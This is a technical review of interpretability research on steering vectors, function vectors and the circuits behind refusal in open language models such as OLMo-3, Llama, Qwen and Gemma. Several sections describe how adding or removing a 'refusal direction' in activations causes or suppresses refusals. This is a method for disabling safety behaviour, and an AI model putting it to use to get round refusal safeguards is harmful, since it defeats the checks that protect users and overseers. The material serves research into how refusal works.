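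Editing one direction was enough in the quaternion task, and editing two was enough in the dihedral task, where the leading direction didn't work by itself. A researcher could not have predicted from the number of dimensions alone that the quaternion model would read the value mainly through a single edge and the dihedral model through several. The quaternion result is still only part of a circuit, because the edge shows how the bit travels but not which components combine it with the move.

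### Function vectors

Most steering vectors come from ordinary models, which have no trained register. Shih and colleagues studied *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task without examples of it. Todd, Li and colleagues introduced function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023).

Normally, a model can pick up a simple task from examples in its prompt. After several pairs such as "hot → cold", it completes "big →" with "small". Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average over correct prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector for a task *t* is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads, a set called *A*:

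$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head *j* in layer *ℓ* on correct prompts for the task.

In GPT-J, the vector was built from ten attention heads. Adding it about a third of the way through the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent when the prompt contained no examples. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples. Adding the average of the whole activation instead gave only 9.5 per cent.

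The same antonym vector produces a different word for each input, so it can't just be pushing the output towards a fixed answer. Later layers must combine it with the input somehow. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a task that the model carries out, and they found that its effect fell sharply when they added it in late layers. They also found that it contains more than a list of likely answers, by building vectors that favoured the same 100 words as the original when converted directly into output probabilities. For naming capitals, such a vector still gave 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 for the original, but for antonyms it gave 5 per cent, compared with 48.

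A function vector can carry information about the prompt's format as well as the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one prompt ending in "salty →", an antonym vector from open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. They also found other attention heads that represented the relation more consistently across formats. Steering with those heads had smaller effects but depended less on the format. The heads that affect the output most may therefore not be the ones that represent the concept most consistently.

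### Steering at the model's own scale

Shih and colleagues first built function vectors for the quaternion model, where they could compare the vectors with the register. Steering with these vectors produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new examples, compared with 80 per cent for the register edit. The two edits had fairly similar effects on behaviour, but they changed the activation differently. The steering edit was more than twice as large, and only 6 to 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the register.

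The team then tested whether a function vector recreates the activation that an ordinary model has when it performs the task naturally. For each of two models, they chose one task and one layer where steering worked well: converting verbs to the past tense at layer 7 of Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 64 test prompts had a correct version and a version with shuffled answers. Every intervention started from the shuffled version, and the score was the change in the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative.

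The reference intervention replaced the final token's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer with its value from the correct prompt. With this replacement, the model chose the right answer on every prompt. An effect of 100 per cent means the same average gain as the reference intervention.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
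| Add the function vector at its effective size | 54% | 82% |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

"Natural size" here is the length of the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The effective vectors were 77 times the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Whatever they did, they were not restoring the activation that the model normally has at that layer. (The refusal direction did work when Arditi and colleagues added a natural amount, so steering doesn't always need such large edits.)

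The natural activation may have failed because information about the task had not yet reached the final token at the patched layer. Shih and colleagues built the vectors from heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but added them at layers 7 and 8. In an ordinary run, those heads have not yet written anything when the model reaches the patched layer. The team also used only three heads in Qwen and one in Llama and multiplied the result by 15 and 10, so the sizes may not carry over to other ways of building function vectors.

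Copying a natural activation does work in other experiments. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), researchers gave a model examples of one task and injected the activation for another. When the examples asked for the last item of a list and the injected activation was for choosing the first, the model chose the first item 78 per cent of the time. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that, on a knowledge task, copying one activation at a suitable layer worked about as well as giving the model real examples. A task state can therefore exist at the final token.

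### Directions of equal size and reassigned labels

An edit many times larger than the natural change might alter the answer regardless of its direction. Shih and colleagues checked this by scaling other directions to the same length as the effective function vector.

| Direction, at equal size | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 54% | 82% |
| The prompt's own change from shuffled to correct | 61% | −10% |
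| Average of such changes on other prompts | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for a different task | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

In Llama, only the function vector for the task being tested had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, so the past-tense vector's success is poor evidence that it represents the past tense. The task and layer also differed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't show that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen.

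The team also tested whether the vector acts as a signal for "the correct answer". They assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the assignment while keeping the task the same. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93 per cent of pairs and Llama on 70 per cent. A vector that meant "correct answer" should push towards the other label after the swap. In Qwen, the vectors pushed towards the same label under both assignments. In both models, the part of the effect that depended on the assignment favoured the wrong answer. These results rule out a general signal for correctness. They are weaker evidence against a task signal, because an instruction to translate a word does not specify which arbitrary label to choose.

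In another test, Shih and colleagues added a vector and subtracted it again some layers later. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The model had evidently not converted the vector into a lasting task state soon after the edit. But the result would be the same if the components that respond to the vector were in late layers.

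### What natural activations can and can't establish

Requiring an edit to produce an activation that some real text could produce would be too strict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost never produces such an activation, even when the steering vector is a difference in means. The register edit also creates an unusual combination, in which the printed token shows one bit and the register holds the other. Later layers still computed with the edited value.

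An edit can also succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use even when the edited activation lies close to natural ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial pathways to four language models. Like the idle pathway in GPT-2's MLP layer, these were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an edit. Switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. Liu and Chen then tried to identify those edits from the distance between the edited activation and the nearest natural one. On a task about pronouns, this score did worse than guessing in all four models, because edits that succeeded through the artificial pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than other successful edits did.

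Liu and Chen had more success when they examined later neurons. They held these neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same output and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This test usually identified the artificial pathways when those pathways drove individual neurons outside the natural ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their values was unnatural. An edit of natural size can therefore still work through the wrong mechanism, so researchers have to examine the computation that follows it.

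### A state held across several activations

Shih and colleagues patched only the final token in their steering tests, so the natural task state could have been at another position or spread over several. Dai and Fan (2026) give an example of such a state in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They asked six open models (20 to 120 billion parameters) to count identical items in a sequence, without special training for the task. A linear probe could decode the count at the final token, but editing along the probe's direction there rarely changed the answer.

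Dai and Fan then replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items, from an early layer upward, with those from a sequence of a different length. They left the text unchanged and added more items after it. For example, if the original sequence had 20 items, the other had 30, and five more followed, a model using the copied state should answer 35 instead of 25. The answer exactly matched the total expected from the copied state in 10 of 13 cases in one model, 9 of 20 in a second and 7 of 18 in a third. These success rates are lower than those for the trained register, but the edited value again served as the starting point for further steps, which a test at the final token alone would not have shown.

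Some models may not keep a running state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how CodeLlama-13B follows changes to the contents of boxes. Probes at the last token found no sign that the model processed the changes one by one across its layers. It seemed to process them in parallel once the prompt identified the relevant box. If so, there may be no intermediate value to edit, and the register of Shih and colleagues may exist only because they trained their model to write down every state.

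Researchers can compare states by how they respond to different operations, even when nobody knows the update rule. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) save a model's internal state before choosing what to ask next, then record its responses to many possible continuations, such as comparing, inverting or updating what it has read. Two states that give the same answer now may respond differently later. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, one compact code shared by all the operations described these responses more concisely than separate codes for each. Blocking the paths associated with the shared code removed 75 per cent of the effect of copying a state, compared with 15 per cent for matched control paths. When Ma and colleagues tested the method on 16 small networks whose structure they knew, it identified 14 correctly and misclassified one network with separate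 codes as having a shared code.

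## How far refusal has been traced from direction to circuit

Since Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, other researchers have looked for the components that write it and those that respond to it, so refusal is a good test of how far a direction can lead towards a circuit. A full account would also identify what information in a request determines how large the activation is along the direction. Researchers have partial answers on all three points, though mostly from different models.

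### What refusal depends on

A chat model can usually judge whether an action is right or wrong. It might use this moral knowledge to decide what to refuse, or it might use something much narrower, such as a signal that a request looks harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigates which.

The main experiment used the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one not. In one pair, for example, the harmful request asks for help embezzling from an employer, and the other asks for help managing the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations from one request's run into the other's and measured how far this moved the model along its refusal direction at the last token before the answer. A parallel measurement used a judgment direction, which separates cases where the model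 is about to approve of an action from those where it is about to disapprove.

Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the patch to the directions along which morally loaded texts differ most from neutral ones. The table gives the restricted patch's effect as a share of the unrestricted patch's.

| Moral directions in the patch | Effect on refusal | Effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
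| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Patching more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Patching a single harm direction, the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, produced 33 per cent of the full effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a signal of harm and not on the broad moral content the model uses for judgments.

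The harm direction has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from paired requests like those in the test, while the moral directions come from stories, fables and everyday moral statements. If the harm direction accounts for 33 per cent of the effect, about two-thirds comes from something else, so the experiment gives better evidence about what refusal mostly doesn't use than about what it does use.

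The gap between the two columns is also uncertain. A related estimate is 21 percentage points (95 per cent interval −7 to 39), and Reblitz-Richardson calculates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs. The 42 pairs came in two batches. The first 23 showed the pattern clearly, but the other 19, selected by screening 48 new pairs, were inconclusive on their own.

All of these figures measure movement along an internal direction, and in OLMo-3 the connection between that direction and actual refusals is not simple. In another test, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction at only one layer while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78, because the model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. Removing the direction throughout the network reduced refusals, as expected, so refusal evidently doesn't depend on that one layer alone.

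Three other open models gave different results:

- In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the moral directions had 85 per cent of the full effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the full effect on judgment. The harm direction alone had 59 per cent of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to depend on broad moral content.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions had 54 per cent of the effect on refusal and the harm direction 38 per cent. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether refusal depended on less moral content than judgment did.
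- In GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers, the refusal direction during the reasoning had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the moral content that remains once harm is taken out. This is only a correlation, as there was no patching experiment.

The Llama result comes from layer 12. At layer 16, patching in harmful content still moved the model towards refusal, but patching it out did not move the model back. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a sign that Llama's refusal is already fixed by that layer. If so, the result depends on the layer, and he acknowledges that the exact choice of layer was open. The preprint has a single author, who treats OLMo-3 as the only causal test and the patching in Llama and Qwen as consistency checks.

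In OLMo-3's public base model, which precedes chat training, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. Comparable random directions mostly stay below 0.07, so the base model has at best a weak version of the direction. The directions for moral content changed much less, with a similarity of 0.757 between the base and chat models. At least in this model, most of the refusal direction seems to have formed during chat training.

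### Which components write the direction

In OLMo-3, many attention heads write along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson used a corrected measure of how much each head writes along it at the last token before the answer. The strongest head supplied 11.7 per cent of the total and the top ten supplied 45 per cent, but it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. MLPs supplied 38 per cent of what all components write along the direction at that token. The content read by the ten strongest heads had cosine similarities of only 0.03 to 0.26 with the harm direction, so none of them simply copies the harm signal, and it remains unclear how that signal is converted into writing along the refusal direction.

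Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, studied refusal in four other open models, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2. They counted each attention block and each MLP as one component. Removing a direction from the residual stream at some layer cancels what all earlier components wrote along it. They instead removed the refusal direction only from the outputs of selected components, and searched for a small set that changed refusal nearly as much. Of the components before the chosen layer, they needed 13 of 27 in Gemma, 11 of 39 in Qwen, 11 of 29 in Phi and 10 of 35 in Mistral, or 28 to 48 per cent. Editing these sets had 88 to 101 per cent of the effect of the residual-stream edit.

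Siu and colleagues call such a set sufficient, meaning that editing these components is enough to suppress refusal, not that the components are enough to sustain it. The result shows that refusal depends on their combined signal, because what the other components write isn't enough to keep the model refusing. Siu and colleagues also tested whether the chosen components could sustain refusal by leaving them alone and editing all the others. This had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi, so in those models the chosen components can sustain refusal even when the others no longer write along the direction. It had a clear though weaker effect in Mistral and especially in Qwen, where refusal must draw on a wider range of components.

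They don't claim to have found the smallest possible sets. Their search discarded one component at a time, and when several were equally dispensable, the order in which they were discarded affected the result. Repeated searches with random tie-breaking produced sets that shared a core of 8 to 12 components.

Siu and colleagues also calculated each chosen component's average contribution to the direction. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions, while MLPs made smaller ones across more layers. In Qwen, the outputs of two of the MLPs pointed against the refusal direction on average, but the edit was less effective when it left them out. A component's average contribution can therefore be misleading about what the component does.

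Siu and colleagues report a second kind of sparsity, among the coordinates of the residual stream. Between 51 and 54 per cent of the coordinates account for 95 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length, and editing with only those coordinates worked nearly as well as using the full direction. They take this as a sign that the direction lines up with the model's own coordinate axes, but in a long vector of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the largest 55 per cent also account for 95 per cent of the squared length. Their control, a randomly rotated copy of the direction, failed to affect refusal. This adds little support for their interpretation, because a random direction should have little effect whether or not it is restricted to its largest coordinates.

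### Why a mechanism can look both sparse and distributed

Siu and colleagues describe the refusal mechanism as sparse, while Reblitz-Richardson describes the writing of the refusal direction as distributed. They studied different models, but both descriptions could be true of the same model.

The results differ partly because the studies count different units. Siu and colleagues count an attention block as one component, but a block can contain dozens of heads. Their set for Phi-4-mini includes only two attention blocks, yet the signal could be spread across every head in both. A model of OLMo-3's size typically has about a thousand heads, so 67 is a small share.

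The two analyses also measure different things, since one adds up contributions along a direction and the other looks for a change in behaviour. Suppose ten components each write 1 unit along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 5. The contributions are perfectly even, so it takes eight components to reach 80 per cent of the total. But removing the direction from any five components lowers the total to 5 and stops the refusal, so a search for the smallest effective set would find that half the components produce the entire effect. All 252 possible sets of five work equally well, so there is no reason to call one of them the mechanism.

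A threshold like this may explain why editing the sets of components that Siu and colleagues found has almost the full effect, even though those sets supply only 50 to 63 per cent of the refusal direction. But the example's even spread doesn't fit Gemma or Phi. In the example, editing the other five components would also stop the refusal, whereas in those two models editing the remaining components did almost nothing.

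### Which components respond to the direction

Researchers can steer a model by keeping the text the same and changing only the activations from one layer onward. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* to trace the effect of refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared runs with and without steering and looked for the connections between components that carry the difference to the output.

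Most circuit studies measure the prediction of a single token, but a refusal spans a whole answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the steered model write an answer, then fed that answer back to it one token at a time. At each position, they compared the model's most likely next token with and without steering, given the same preceding text.

Suppose the answer so far is "I". With steering, the logits are 5 for "cannot" and 2 for "can", a difference of 3. Without steering, they are 1 and 4, a difference of −3. If patching one connection from the steered run into the unsteered run raises the difference from −3 to −1, that connection has an effect of 2 at this position. Cheng and colleagues averaged these effects over the answer and over many prompts, leaving out positions where both runs prefer the same token. Qwen has 195,865 connections after the steering layer, so they estimated the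 effects from gradients instead of patching each connection.

To test a circuit, they steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. They reached 85 per cent faithfulness with 8 to 11 per cent of the connections: about 900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. The connections outside the circuit had a faithfulness near zero when used alone, which rules out a second, separate route that could carry the steering effect by itself. Wang and colleagues used a more demanding test of completeness, removing many different parts of their circuit.

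### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues compared, in Gemma and Llama, the difference in means with two vectors they had trained, one to make example answers more probable and the other to make the model favour one of two contrasting answers. The three vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. But a larger circuit for one vector contained roughly 90 per cent or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 10 per cent.

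This is possible because, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, vectors can differ in ways that later components ignore. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this when they set 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's coordinates to zero and kept most of its effect. The coordinates that mattered also overlapped between methods more than expected by chance.

Some of the overlap between circuits is expected because all three vectors enter at the same layer and affect the same behaviour. Components that help produce the words of a refusal would probably appear in any refusal circuit, even if the vectors acted differently before that point.

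### Attention patterns and copied content

Cheng and colleagues also tested how the vector affects attention heads. At each step of the answer, they ran the model without steering, saved the attention patterns, and used them in the steered run. Steering could then change what information the heads copied, but not which tokens they copied it from. They compared this with other ways of blocking parts of the steering effect.

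| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention patterns | 8.83% |
| All changes to the content that heads copy | 64% |
| The vector's direct contribution to that content | 47% |
| The vector's direct contribution to the inputs of MLPs | 45% |

The loss from fixing attention patterns ranged from 3 to 15 per cent across the models and prompt sets, so the vector works mainly through what attention heads copy and through the MLPs.

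Cheng and colleagues could partly interpret what the heads do with the vector. They multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and looked for the tokens closest to the result. One trained vector in Gemma was unreadable by itself, with top tokens such as "disambiguazione" (Italian for "disambiguation"). After it passed through certain heads, its top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "integrity". One head consistently turned all three vectors into words related to "forbidden". The researchers picked these words from each head's top 20 tokens, so the examples look tidier than the full lists. They didn't examine the MLPs closely, even though blocking the vector's direct effect on them removed nearly half of the steering effect.

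### From steered runs to ordinary refusals

Cheng and colleagues found their circuits by comparing steered with unsteered runs, so the circuits show how an added vector affects the answer. A model that refuses a harmful request without steering may use the same connections, but it could also depend on others.

There are reasons to expect some overlap. One of the vectors is a difference in means, and the researchers added it at its original size, so the added change is about as large as the typical difference between harmless and harmful prompts. It would be surprising if components responded strongly to a change of this size when researchers added it but did nothing when the model's own earlier layers produced it.

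But steering differs from an ordinary refusal in one important way, which is that the researchers added the vector at *every* token position. If *s* is the added vector, and we leave out the rescaling of the stream, the output of a head becomes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(h_j + s)\,W_{OV} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV} + s\,W_{OV}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the attention weights, because they sum to one and the same vector is present at every position. The head copies that vector in full wherever it attends, which makes it less surprising that steering works with fixed attention patterns.

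In an ordinary request, the evidence of harm comes from particular words, and the model has to move that evidence to the position where it begins its answer. A head that attends to the wrong words will miss it. Attention patterns could therefore matter much more for an ordinary refusal than for a steered one, especially in the layers before the steering layer, which Cheng and colleagues' circuits leave out. In the indirect-object circuit, for comparison, a central group of heads changes where later heads attend.

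A direct test would use pairs of harmful and harmless requests without steering. For each pair, it would run the harmful request with the steering circuit's connections intact, hold all other connections at their values from the harmless request, and check whether the model still refuses. High faithfulness would show that the steering circuit can also produce ordinary refusals.

The experiments on OLMo-3 and those by Siu and colleagues concern signals that the model produces itself, but they cover only how the direction arises. These results and Cheng and colleagues' circuits might fit together as a refusal circuit, but someone would have to test them as one circuit. Gemma 2 2B is the only model that both Siu's and Cheng's teams studied, and they used different components, different measures and separately computed directions.

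### Refusal heads and features

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for individual attention heads involved in refusal. They asked whether models decline for lack of knowledge in the same way as they decline for safety. They built 213 sets of four similar prompts. In one set, each prompt asks for a different phone number. A model should decline to give a fictional character's number because there is no answer, and decline to give the number of a resident of the user's apartment building for privacy. It should answer when asked for the number of the Library of Congress or the building's management office.

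Son and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of refusal by taking the difference in mean activations between prompts the model should decline and their answerable counterparts. In six models, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The prompts in a set share their topic and wording, so a difference in topic can't easily explain this similarity. The two kinds of refusal separated more clearly in the last layers, where one direction was associated with words such as "presently" and the other with words such as "legal" and "privacy".

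Son and colleagues then chose the five heads that contribute most to the shared part of the two directions. Disabling these heads reduced activation along the shared direction more than disabling random heads did, and patching their outputs from refused prompts into answerable ones increased it. The team measured only this activation, not whether the model refused. Because they had chosen the heads for writing along the direction, disabling them was almost certain to reduce that activation. In two of the three models tested this way, the heads were in the last fifth of the network, well after the layer where the two directions agreed most, so they may contribute more to wording a refusal than to determining whether the model refuses. Son and colleagues acknowledge that the heads don't establish "a complete causal circuit".

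In 2023, researchers experimented on Llama-2-7b-chat with 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a …", and found six heads that contributed strongly to refusal. When they copied these heads' outputs from a harmful prompt into a request about making a pie, the model offered to help but warned against ingredients "such as drugs or underage labor". Doubling the heads' contribution produced a full refusal. The answers were still about pies, so the heads had changed how the model treated the request without changing its subject. The researchers considered these experiments insufficient for a full picture of the refusal circuit because they had studied mostly one prompt format and one kind of harm.

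Anthropic's 2025 attribution graph for a harmful request covers more of the path to refusal than a list of attention heads does. Lindsey and colleagues built it for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its features include some for harmful requests. But it has the usual limits of their graphs, such as treating attention patterns as fixed. If those patterns help gather the evidence of harm, the graph leaves out part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and say their examples are a biased sample, because their tools work better on some mechanisms than on others.

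The table summarises how much of a refusal circuit researchers have found.

| Part of the circuit | Known for the models tested | Partly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What refusal depends on | In OLMo-3, 16 moral directions carry only about a quarter of the effect of patching between paired requests | One harm direction carries about a third of that effect; Llama seems to use broader moral content | What carries the rest, and how far refusal follows the user's intent rather than the topic |
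| What writes the direction | In OLMo-3, many heads and MLPs contribute | In four other models, editing 10 to 13 attention blocks and MLPs has most of the effect of the full edit | How these components compute the amount from the text of a request |
| What responds to it | In three models, 8 to 11% of later connections carry 85% of the steering effect | Attention heads turn some vectors into words about prohibition; different vectors use similar circuits in two models | What the MLPs do, and whether ordinary refusals take the same route |
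| The path from request to refusal | Editing the direction can cause or prevent refusals | An attribution graph traces one request in a replacement model of Claude 3.5 Haiku | A circuit that passes tests of faithfulness and completeness on ordinary, unsteered requests |

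## What one concept in one model says about others

Most of the refusal experiments compared clearly harmful requests with clearly harmless ones, and each circuit study covered only a few models. The results might extend to other reasons for refusing, other concepts or other models, but each extension needs its own evidence because a result can carry over well in one respect and badly in another.

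### Other kinds of refusal

Models decline many harmless requests, such as a question about how their weekend was or a request to edit a text that the user forgot to include. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety or content rules, two concern things the model can't do, two concern requests that are too vague or incomplete to answer, and one consists of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each category, the team computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that don't.

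The directions were distinct. In Gemma, their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or information. Ten of the 11 directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts, which should make them more alike, so the true differences may be larger.

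Yet adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse more. Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the steering strength they report for Gemma, the model refused 92 to 100 per cent of the first group and 93 to 100 per cent of the second, depending on the direction. They conclude that the directions work like a single control knob.

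Some of this agreement is a ceiling effect, since a model that refuses everything gets the same score whichever direction caused the refusals. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off with weaker steering, but the clearest exceptions are cases that stayed below the ceiling. The direction for incomplete requests produced refusal rates of 65 and 70 per cent in Llama, and 50 and 47 per cent in Qwen, where it had no net effect.

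The refusals also differed in content, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. Steering with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and other directions led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

To find what the directions have in common, the team used *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For each category, they selected the ten features whose rate of activity differed most between correct refusals and correct answers. A small core of features recurred across categories, while many others, such as those linked to legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. The features' labels are less certain than this overlap, because a language model helped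 to write them and several core features received labels about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another.

A shared core can explain how distinct directions have similar effects. Suppose the direction for category *k* is

$$v_k = \frac{s + t_k}{\sqrt 2}$$

where *s* is a unit vector common to all categories, $t_k$ is a unit vector specific to one, and all of these vectors are perpendicular. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is typical of what Joad and colleagues found. Adding *a* times any of them raises the amount along *s* by the same 0.71*a*. If *s* determines whether the model refuses and $t_k$ how it words the refusal, every direction steers equally well but produces its own style.

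In this example, the directions are less interchangeable for removal than for steering. If a refusal in category *j* has the activation $s + t_j$, ablating $v_j$ leaves nothing along *s*, while ablating another category's direction leaves half of it, so the refusal may survive. Consistent with this, Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent for requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. However, one of their tables shows a much smaller effect for the same direction on a pool of prompts from all categories. Different test prompts may account for this discrepancy, but it makes the removal results weaker evidence than the steering results.

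All the features come from the token just before the answer. The model may already have settled on refusing by then, so the shared core could belong to a late stage that many different processes lead to. Joad and colleagues cite several studies that suggest this. Zhao and others (2025) found directions related to harm in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's request, and Zhang and Sun (2026) separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. A model may well detect a dangerous request and an incomplete one in quite different ways and still pass both results through *s*.

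### Many directions and one reader

Even a single kind of refusal can have many effective directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families to meet three conditions. Adding the direction should cause refusals, removing it should prevent them, and removing it should barely change the answers to harmless requests. They then searched for several perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination

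$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

also meets the conditions, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. Such a set is a *concept cone*. They found cones of more than one dimension, each of which contains infinitely many refusal directions.

A cone can exist even when later computation uses only one quantity, so finding one does not show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the model refuses if their sum is greater than 1. A harmful request gives (1, 1) and a harmless one gives (0, 0).

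| Direction | Sum for the harmful request after removing the direction | Sum for the harmless request after adding twice the direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, so it answers | 2, so it refuses |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.04, so it answers | 2.8, so it refuses |
| (0, 1) | 1, so it answers | 2, so it refuses |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.96, so it still refuses | 0.4, so it still answers |

Every direction without a negative entry passes both tests, because removing a unit vector $(v_1, v_2)$ leaves a sum of $1 - 2v_1v_2$. Removing a direction from (0, 0) changes nothing, so these directions also meet the third condition. The model therefore has a two-dimensional cone, although it checks only one sum.

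Wollschläger and colleagues use more than the cone to argue for separate mechanisms. They point out that perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so they propose a stricter criterion, *representational independence*, which requires that intervening on one direction leaves the other unaffected across layers. They report several refusal directions that satisfy it. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms than a cone is, but training selected these directions for their effects, so we would still want to know which components write them in ordinary runs.

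### Which concepts can be steered

Refusal is unusually easy to steer compared with many other concepts. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and others as a case where a probe decodes a property accurately but steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. Researchers have since tried to predict when steering will work.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, starts from the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the later layers did not exist. The main measure is the share of prompts for which this already gives the right answer. Leaving out rescaling,

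$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v\,(W_U h_\ell^{(i)})_v = t_i\right]$$

where $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation for prompt *i* at layer *ℓ*, $W_U$ is the output matrix, $t_i$ is the right token, and the bracket counts 1 when the top-scoring token is the right one. If this works for 11 of 44 prompts, $A_{\text{lin}}$ is 0.25. Chance is close to zero, because the right token has to beat the whole vocabulary.

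Billa uses two further measures to diagnose failures. The first is how much accuracy improves over $A_{\text{lin}}$ when a small trained network corrects the activation. A large gain means the information is present but not in a form the output matrix can use. For geography questions in Gemma 2 2B, the correction raised the best accuracy from 28 to 100 per cent. The second measure is how much a small random change to the activation grows by the time it reaches the output.

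To compare concepts fairly, Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers each, using consistent templates and about 22 prompts per answer. Billa then added the difference in means and recorded the largest increase in the target answer's probability at any layer. Across 24 families, the rank correlation between this increase and the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For the family about which continent a place is in, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. Most families about odd and even numbers had an $A_{\text{lin}}$ below 0.05, and steering hardly affected them. An earlier comparison, which used families with different formats, had found a rank correlation of only 0.18.

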